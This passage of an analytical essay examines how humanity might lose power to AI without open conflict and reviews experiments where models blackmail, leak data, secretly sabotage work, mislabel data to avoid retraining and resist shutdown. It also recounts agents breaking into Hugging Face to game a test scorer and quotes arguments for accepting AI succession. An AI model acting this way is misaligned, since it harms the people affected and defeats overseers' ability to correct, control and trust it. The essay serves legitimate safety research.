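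*Culture.* An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them or loses them to ideas that serve them better. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. A pattern of behaviour can therefore pass from one model to another. But people did much of the spreading, and Sydney caused little harm, so it is weak evidence about whether a destructive ideology could survive without human followers.

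Kulveit and colleagues warn that if governments taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Owning shares might not protect people's power either. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, though, so the example supports the prediction of relative disempowerment better than the prediction of absolute disempowerment.

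Companies want profits, governments want security and revenue, and users want convenience. Each AI system may do what its operator asks. The people involved may not notice the overall change, and noticing it might not help, because a company or country that held back alone would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect most limits on AI to be temporary, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

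Their argument describes a mechanism but does not show how likely it is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through a similar gradual process at 50%, but this is one person's judgement.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would survive for a long time in misery. They consider three futures: humans and AIs coexist peacefully, humans control AIs, or AIs control humans. Lasting misery seems unlikely in the first two. In the third, the AIs would have to intend it, because AIs that were merely competing for resources would have no reason to leave people even a bare subsistence.

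This list leaves out the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which nobody is in control. Rents can rise beyond what tenants can pay even if no landlord wants them to be homeless. Cappelen and colleagues' second point is harder to answer. A process that nobody controls might not stop at subsistence either, so it could well end in extinction instead of lasting poverty.

### Slow damage and sudden collapse

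Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may keep working smoothly after they stop serving people. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) focuses more on institutions that break down. She contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

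The smaller disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which researchers usually classify as social harms and study separately from existential risk. A country may be able to cope with a banking crisis as long as people trust the government and the power stays on. But if disinformation has destroyed that trust and cyberattacks have damaged the grid, an ordinary banking crisis might lead to a wider collapse.

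People with very different aims can contribute to such a collapse without intending or foreseeing it. A criminal who attacks a power company has interests opposed to those of its customers, but an engineer who installs an unreliable AI system there may want exactly what the customers want.

We cannot infer from the speed of a catastrophe whether it involves fighting or ends in extinction. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems might slowly accumulate power and then destroy humanity all at once. A decisive event, such as a sudden nuclear war, might also leave survivors living at bare subsistence.

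Risks that build slowly are harder to act on, however. In an exchange with Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh observes that no single year of AI development may raise the danger enough to justify a ban. Suppose people will accept a total risk of 5%, and each year of development adds half a percentage point. Each increase is small, but the total passes the limit in the eleventh year. Cappelen and colleagues reply that a careful decision-maker would set such a limit and account for how each year's progress makes later development harder to stop. They concede that governments would struggle to agree on a ban in practice.

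*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both gradual accounts for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This seems a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's account, because a country whose banks and power grid were failing might have to stop building data centres long before the damage became permanent.

### Ruled by a friendly AI

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if computers gained control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligent AI care about people. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even if they succeeded completely, we would not be free.

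His argument uses the republican theory of freedom, which has nothing to do with any political party. Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, holds that you are free only if nobody dominates you, whereas on a more familiar view you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. Even someone who never interferes in your choices dominates you if they can do so arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces them to consider your interests and opinions. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

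A friendly AI might interfere only for our own good, but Sparrow argues that this would not make its power any less arbitrary than a benevolent dictator's. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge its use and, if they remain unconvinced, stop it. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but most writers on superintelligence assume that people could not overthrow a superintelligent AI. Its good intentions would then be their only protection.

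The AI might instead ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow thinks this doesn't help if the AI could ignore the answer. Even if the AI never wanted to harm us, he thinks it would also have to be unable to, perhaps because its design made such a wish impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, and points out that fixed motives would also preserve any mistake its makers made about what people want.

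Humans and the AI could share all their values here, including a love of freedom. Such an AI would presumably want to make itself easier to resist. If it could do so only by giving up the abilities that made it useful for curing diseases, humans might ask it not to. Everybody would then know about the domination and prefer it to losing those abilities. Bales also sees a possibility that groups of AI systems could build institutions that restrain their own members, so that none could rule people arbitrarily.

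Whether friendly rule is a catastrophe depends on how much non-domination matters. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Professor Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might reduce our freedom but denies that this would be bad. Luck says the right kind of agent would give us as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons. Sparrow himself allows that people might sometimes be right to accept life under such rule, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

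If Pettit is right about freedom, some domination through AI may already exist. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms can influence people without their noticing, and that users have little power over these algorithms. This doesn't require the algorithms to have values of their own, because the companies that run them hold the power.

### Successors that people would welcome

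If Francis I and Charles V had shared an impartial value, they would not have fought over Milan, but Francis would still have lost it. Humanity could lose in the same way if people and AI systems both cared only about how much good there was in the universe, and AI systems could produce more of it than people could.

Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems can feel pleasure, and can produce more of it than humans from the same energy, the view implies that they should have the energy. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs.

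The essay quotes and criticises the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, in the long run, a world of such digital "super-beneficiaries" would have much greater total wellbeing than a world of life as we know it. But they also describe a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources.

A simple calculation shows why that compromise might appeal to a utilitarian, and why it does not reassure critics. Suppose each of a million units of energy can produce 1 unit of wellbeing in humans or 1,000 in AIs. Giving all the energy to AIs produces a billion units of wellbeing. Reserving 100 units of energy for humans reduces that total by 99,900, or about 0.01%. A strict utilitarian would still rather leave humans nothing, but anyone who gave human survival even a little extra weight might accept so small a loss. Now suppose the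 only way to guarantee human survival also creates a 1% risk that the AI civilisation never comes into being. This lowers expected wellbeing by 10 million units, about a hundred times as much as the reserve does. The essay is mainly about choices of this second kind.

Other people welcome AI successors for reasons unrelated to pleasure. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, the computer scientist Richard Sutton said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. When asked about human extinction, he said it would be OK if people really were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be. Guillaume Verdon, who wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe, thinks permanent attachment to the human form is too restrictive. The essay also cites a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step. These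 remarks are weak evidence of what the speakers would do, because a hostile critic chose them and Sutton's answer about extinction is conditional.

The case for AI freedom can also start from fairness. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares a sufficiently sophisticated AI to a child. We let children grow up, take on adult freedoms and perhaps become powerful, so it would be wrong to deny those freedoms to an AI with the same kind of mind just because it isn't biological. This argument supports sharing the future with AI systems. It would lead to humans being replaced only if AI systems went on to gain nearly all the influence, as each generation of children eventually does.

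It is uncertain how many people in the industry would accept replacement. Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% or so because they think it will be fitter to survive. These figures don't come from a survey. The essay's other evidence is largely personal and professional ties between AI company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Such ties don't show what anyone would choose, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

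If everyone freely agreed to make way for AI successors, nobody's interests would be opposed, and everyone would know what was happening. But most people today would surely refuse. A utilitarian who released an AI to overrule them would therefore be in conflict with other humans, even if the AI perfectly shared its maker's values.

The essay favours AI systems with commonsense morality and recommends a theory called Eigenism, on which each of us should care more about those we are more closely connected to. Eigenism makes sense of a parent's love for her own child, but an AI that followed it might prioritise copies of itself over humans, unless its designers made sure that it counted humans among its closest connections.

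### AI that does as its users want

An AI with no ambitions and no moral views could still help some humans ruin others. Kulveit and colleagues note that rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 officers to fire on a crowd, and the order fails if more than 200 refuse. If obedient machines replace 900 of the officers, the order will succeed even if all 100 who remain refuse.

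Rivalry between countries also pushes governments to hand decisions to AI, since an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Cappelen and colleagues add that a race to develop AI could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before either had built a powerful system. Humans would be fighting each other over AI, which would itself have to do very little.

When people use AI against other people, the AI wants what its user wants, if it wants anything. The conflict is between the humans, who usually know they have enemies. Making AI systems more faithful to their users would not help, and could make things worse, because an AI that replaces a soldier would obey orders the soldier could have refused.

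Developers could build systems that refuse such orders. But the systems would then decide which human commands to follow, and Sparrow's objection would apply if nobody could overrule them. A public procedure for challenging refusals might avoid both dangers if the ruler could not take control of it.

Whether a successful tyrant would have defeated "humanity" depends partly on how the word is defined. He would dominate nearly everyone and might leave them unable to live decent lives. But humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still direct civilisation.

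### Does every loss show opposed interests?

A critic might say that all these cases do involve a conflict, because if humanity ends up worse off, something must have been acting against its interests.

An interest can be set back without anyone opposing it. An earthquake sets back the interests of the people whose houses it destroys, and the crews of the two planes that collided over Überlingen died even though everyone involved wanted the planes to miss each other. A loss is not evidence of opposed interests unless we know that someone stood to gain from it. Nor does it show opposed goals, which require each party to pursue something that would stop the other from achieving its goal.

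| Route | What the AI wants | Whose interests are opposed? | Must anyone be aware of the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | What its operator asks for, if anything | Workers and employers, citizens and rulers, competing firms and states | No |
| Accumulating damage | Often nothing beyond its task | Attackers and victims, but nobody where the damage is accidental | No |
| Friendly rule | What is good for people | Nobody, if people prefer the AI to keep its power | No |
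| Replacement that everyone welcomes | The greatest total good | Nobody | No, but people must know they are being replaced |
| Replacement that a few impose | The same as those few | Its supporters and everyone else | Only those who impose it |
| Obedient AI | What its user wants | The user and other humans | No, though rivals usually are |

If "conflict" includes conflict among humans, the critic is right about obedient AI, imposed replacement and much of gradual disempowerment. Suppose each of 1,000 citizens can let an AI decide how she votes. This saves her time worth 1, but she stops paying attention, so officials become slightly less careful and every citizen, including her, loses 0.002. Each citizen therefore gains 0.998 by handing over her vote, but if all of them do it, each saves 1 and loses 2. Each would like the others to keep paying attention, so this is a mixed-motive game, and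 Hammond and colleagues would call the result a conflict. But all the players are citizens and the AI has no stake in the outcome, so the example does not support a claim of conflict between AI and humanity.

Even this opposition disappears if handing over a decision harms only the person who does it, by slowly eroding her ability to judge for herself, and nobody foresees the harm. A whole population could lose its independence this way without anyone benefiting from another person's loss. There would also be no conflict under Boulding's definition, which requires the parties to be aware that their wishes clash.

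Rule by a friendly AI still counts as humanity losing without a conflict if people want the AI to keep its power, or if the AI would gladly give up that power but cannot. If people ask for the power back and the AI refuses, its interests and theirs are opposed in at least this respect, however kind it is.

The clearest case is one in which everyone welcomes humanity's replacement by AI. Extinction may still be bad for the people who die, but that doesn't put them in conflict with the AI. Someone who volunteers for a fatal mission sacrifices her own welfare for something she values more, and she is not in conflict with the officer who accepts her offer.

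A person's choice counts for less if someone else spent years training them to make it. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing an AI to want to serve would impair its autonomy, even though it would get what it wanted. Something similar could happen to humans who had relied on AI systems for news, friendship and moral advice for decades. They might sincerely welcome their successors, even if no AI had intended to persuade them. Their agreement would show that nobody's wishes conflicted at the time, but it would be poor evidence that humans had lost nothing.

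## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show

Since 2025, researchers have placed language models in situations where harming someone would help the model pursue a goal or stay in use. Some of these experiments vary the model's goal and the threat of removal separately, so they can show whether models cause harm even without a conflict of goals.

### Varying the goal and the threat

In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the study *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, each AI model tested worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers recorded whether the model blackmailed him. In other scenarios, the model could leak confidential documents, or cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die.

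In the standard version, the instructions told the model to serve American interests while the company was shifting to a global strategy. Another version mentioned no goals. Independently of this, the emails said either that the company would replace the model or that the model would keep running unchanged. *Agentic Misalignment*, from the public collection of AI tests Inspect Evals, gives the original results for Claude Opus 4 beside those of a rerun with ten trials per version.

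| Do the goals clash? | Does the model face replacement? | Harmful action | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blackmail | 96% | 90% |
| No goal mentioned | Yes | Blackmail | 86% | 80% |
| Yes | No | Leaking | 57% | 100% |
| No | No | Any | Models acted ethically | No figure |

The last row comes from a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which gives no number. Other models behaved similarly to Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash also blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

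So blackmail did not require a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's. But in the second row, the company wanted to replace the model, so their interests still conflicted if the model preferred to stay in use. The harm stopped in the control, the only condition that removed both sources of conflict.

The individual rates are less reliable than this pattern. If the true rate of leaking were 57%, all ten trials would end in leaks in only about one of every 280 sets of ten trials, so something besides luck probably differed between the original and the rerun. The table also compares blackmail with leaking, so we can't tell from it whether the goal or the threat matters more.

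Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *TrustMI*. They ran all three scenarios on six openly available models, 25 times per version. The table compares a goal clash plus replacement with replacement alone, as an average over the six models and for one of them, Qwen 3.5 27B.

| Harmful action | Six models, both | Six models, replacement only | Qwen, both | Qwen, replacement only |
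|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 13% | 11% | 76% | 64% |
| Leaking | 55% | 5% | 96% | 4% |
| Leaving the executive to die | 27% | 7% | 56% | 0% |

Qwen committed nearly all the blackmail. Leaking depended almost entirely on the goal, which had little effect on blackmail. This may be because blackmail can directly stop a model from being replaced, while a leak is mostly useful to a model with a further goal that the leak serves.

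Lasnier and colleagues also tested a milder threat, in which the model faced new restrictions instead of replacement. When goals clashed, the six-model averages were 14%, 54% and 28%, almost the same as under the threat of replacement. This counts against the idea that the models were mainly trying to survive, though restrictions could also have stopped them from pursuing the assigned goal.

Smaller models often blackmailed only when they faced both the goal clash and the threat. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a forum report, found that blackmail disappeared when either was missing. With the clash alone, the model Gemma 3 12B considered using the affair for blackmail in 90% of its responses but decided against it each time.

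None of these results shows what a model wants for its own sake. A model might blackmail the executive because it wants to survive, because it is pursuing the goal in its instructions, or because it is continuing a story whose details all point towards blackmail. All three would produce the same email. Running the experiment without an assigned goal rules out only the second explanation.

The scenarios are also artificial. According to Fortune, Anthropic called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived", and DLA Piper notes that models turned to harmful actions when ethical options were unavailable. The measured rates can also be too low. Thomson, who built a tool for checking AI tests, found that the automatic scorer counted blackmail only if the model mentioned the compromising information directly in an email to the victim, so it missed subtler pressure.

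### The same test on models of 2026

Many newer models no longer blackmail anyone in this test. *From 8B to Frontier*, a forum report from May 2026, covers 22 models with 100 runs per condition. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed the executive, even when they were told that no human would review their actions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed him in 95% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 99%.

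Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on the test. It attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted largely of ordinary chats and did not cover models that act through software tools. In one experiment, training a model on examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%.

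The newer models still face the goal conflict and the threat in the test. If their behaviour is genuine, opposed interests do not have to lead an AI to attack. In the emergency-alert scenario, GPT-5.5 considered exploiting the situation in 68% of its responses but never did, so the models had not simply overlooked the opportunity. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. That distinction applies here because a model can see that a harmful act would be useful and still have stronger reasons against it.

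The models may also behave well because they recognize the test, which has been public since 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs, and outside testers cannot see GPT-5.5's full reasoning. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication that produced only refusals and unfinished answers heading towards refusal. It concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

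### Helping with fraud and objecting to orders

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where models cause harm by doing what their users ask. One fictional user is closing his company and wants to hide from its investors a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created company records to help him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. The user's interests conflict with the investors', but the AI is not in conflict with its user. This is a small-scale example of an obedient AI helping one person harm others.

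In some other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 turned against the founder and warned the investors. That is a conflict between an AI and its user, but many people would take the AI's side. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse in such cases. Lynch and colleagues also think refusal is safer, because the model could be wrong about its user's guilt.

In a second scenario, researchers at an AI company plan to alter a model in a way that might remove its ability to withdraw consent. The project leader has overruled the AI assistant's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12, and in four of the eight runs where it didn't write this. So suspicion of a test does not reliably make a model behave better.

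A simpler experiment provides the clearest evidence that a model was pursuing an aim of its own. Claude models read records in which another AI had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments designed to distress AI systems. They had to label whether that AI had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "no". When the prompt said that records labeled "no" would be used to train future models to stop refusing such requests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of its answers. When the prompt said that records labeled "yes" would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label in 3%.

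The record and the correct answer were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 17% of answers when it could decline. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11% of answers in the first version, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that concerned issues Claude models tend to care about.

Here the models' apparent aims conflicted with their operator's instructions, and the models were dishonest about it. But many people also oppose mass surveillance, and evidence that an AI's values conflict with its operator's doesn't by itself show that they conflict with humanity's. An AI that had absorbed common human moral views would disagree with some of its operators, as human employees do.

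Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour and adjusted them to particular models. The rates they found therefore do not show how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In other experiments, researchers give a model one harmless task and then try to shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers warned each model that its next request for a problem would start a program that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

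The person who set the maths problems presumably wanted answers, and the model appeared to have the same goal. They differed only over whether the model should keep running until it finished, like the operator and the AI system in the hospital backup case. This could be a clash of instrumental goals between parties with the same final goal, or a misunderstanding about which of two instructions took priority.

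An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. The figure dropped to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Some readers took the results as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested whether unclear instructions could explain them instead. They told three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, and all resistance stopped. It also stopped when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing this.

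Unclear instructions are therefore the better explanation for most of the resistance. Grok 4's 67% rate is harder to explain as confusion, although a model can give too much weight to finishing a task without having a goal of self-preservation. A useful further test would be to order the shutdown after the last problem, because a model whose only goal was to finish the problems would then have no reason to resist.

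These results may differ from those of the blackmail study partly because the models had different instructions. In the blackmail study, the prospect of replacement was enough to lead many models to blackmail, but nobody had told them to accept replacement. The DeepMind models had a clear instruction to allow the shutdown, and following it harmed no one.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad also points out that most of the thirteen models showed little sign of resisting shutdown. None of them faced a situation where staying on would do serious harm, so the experiment does not show whether a model would resist shutdown to carry out a catastrophe.

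### Games, framing and trust

Researchers also have language models play the games that theorists use to analyse conflict. The payoffs are explicit, so we can at least see which choices would serve the player's stated interests.

In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models play many two-player games for ten rounds each. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even though the other player went back to cooperating. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The payoffs were the same, so the change came from GPT-4's information about the other player.

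GPT-4 did poorly in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. Suppose a meeting is worth 10 to the player who prefers the place and 7 to the other, and missing each other is worth nothing. If they take turns, each averages 8.5. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own favourite even when the other player alternated. With these payoffs, GPT-4 would average 5 and its partner 3.5. Both would do worse than if they took turns, although neither wants the other to do badly.

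Models from different companies also respond differently to the same payoffs. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini models exploited partners who always cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this hurt their results. Anthropic's model was the quickest to cooperate again after a partner defected. The payoffs alone are therefore not enough to predict whether two AI systems will fight.

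Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari (2024) had language models play several games, including the stag hunt, which is an assurance game. They varied the story around the payoffs, for example by describing the players as friends or as leaders of rival countries. GPT-3.5's choices depended mainly on the story and little on the payoffs, while GPT-4's and Llama 2's depended on both. If models of this kind negotiated for governments, calling the other side a rival might make them less cooperative even if peace were best for everyone.

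All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they were playing for points described in a prompt. A model that defects in a game may only be imitating what textbooks say about that game. The results are better evidence that beliefs and framing can change a model's choices than that a particular model would start a conflict.

Lasnier and colleagues changed trust more directly, by altering the model's internal activity while it worked. When it faced a goal conflict and the threat of replacement, Qwen 3.5 27B blackmailed the executive in 76% of runs without any change, in 8% when they made it much less trusting, and in 92% when they made it slightly more trusting. A much larger increase in trust reduced the rate to 48%. These results are nearly the opposite of what we would expect if fear drove harmful action, as it does in an assurance game, because a less trusting model should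 then be more dangerous.

But "trust" in this experiment means willingness to act on claims the model cannot check. The researchers changed how the model responded to everything it read from users and tools, including the emails. A distrustful model may have doubted the whole story about the shutdown and the affair, and so had less reason to act on it. The experiment does not show what a model would do if it believed people were about to attack it.

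### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit known software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two staff members from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI.

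OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

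The attack also depended on a mistake. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, but they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of them attacked a company to get past this check. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by handing in the answers they had.

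The agents' instrumental goals clashed with Hugging Face's. The agents were trying to get information they expected to find on its servers, and the company was trying to keep intruders out. METR's account gives no sign that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face or cared about its business. If the information had been on a public website, they would have had little reason to break in.

The agents' goals also differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do by the permitted method, but the agents tried to pass by almost any method. They had instructions against this and recognized that the attack was outside their task. We don't know whether they valued passing for its own sake. Training might have given them a lasting desire for high scores or merely a habit of persisting with any assigned task. METR also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help other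 agents, and one researcher noted that training had rewarded collaboration in some cases.

The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence, since agents with the modest aim of passing a test sought passwords and control of other people's computers. It fits the prediction of self-preservation less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances of passing or end their runs, to help others learn about the scorer. The forum version of the *Brief independent investigation* also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

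These conclusions about motives are provisional. The investigators relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and those agents made errors. The investigators also could not question the main model, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted.

Goldstein's account of AI–human war requires AI systems that can act as a group, and this incident is evidence that hundreds of agents can do so for several days. However, about 95% of them were copies of the same model, and they shared a problem to solve. Even then, their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. A coalition of different AI systems with different employers would have more to disagree about.

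The agents were also far weaker than the opponents in Goldstein's model. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. They could do damage, but they could not resist the companies as a state might resist a rival. Neither company had to offer the agents anything to make them stop, so the incident doesn't show whether humans and AI systems of similar power would reach a settlement.
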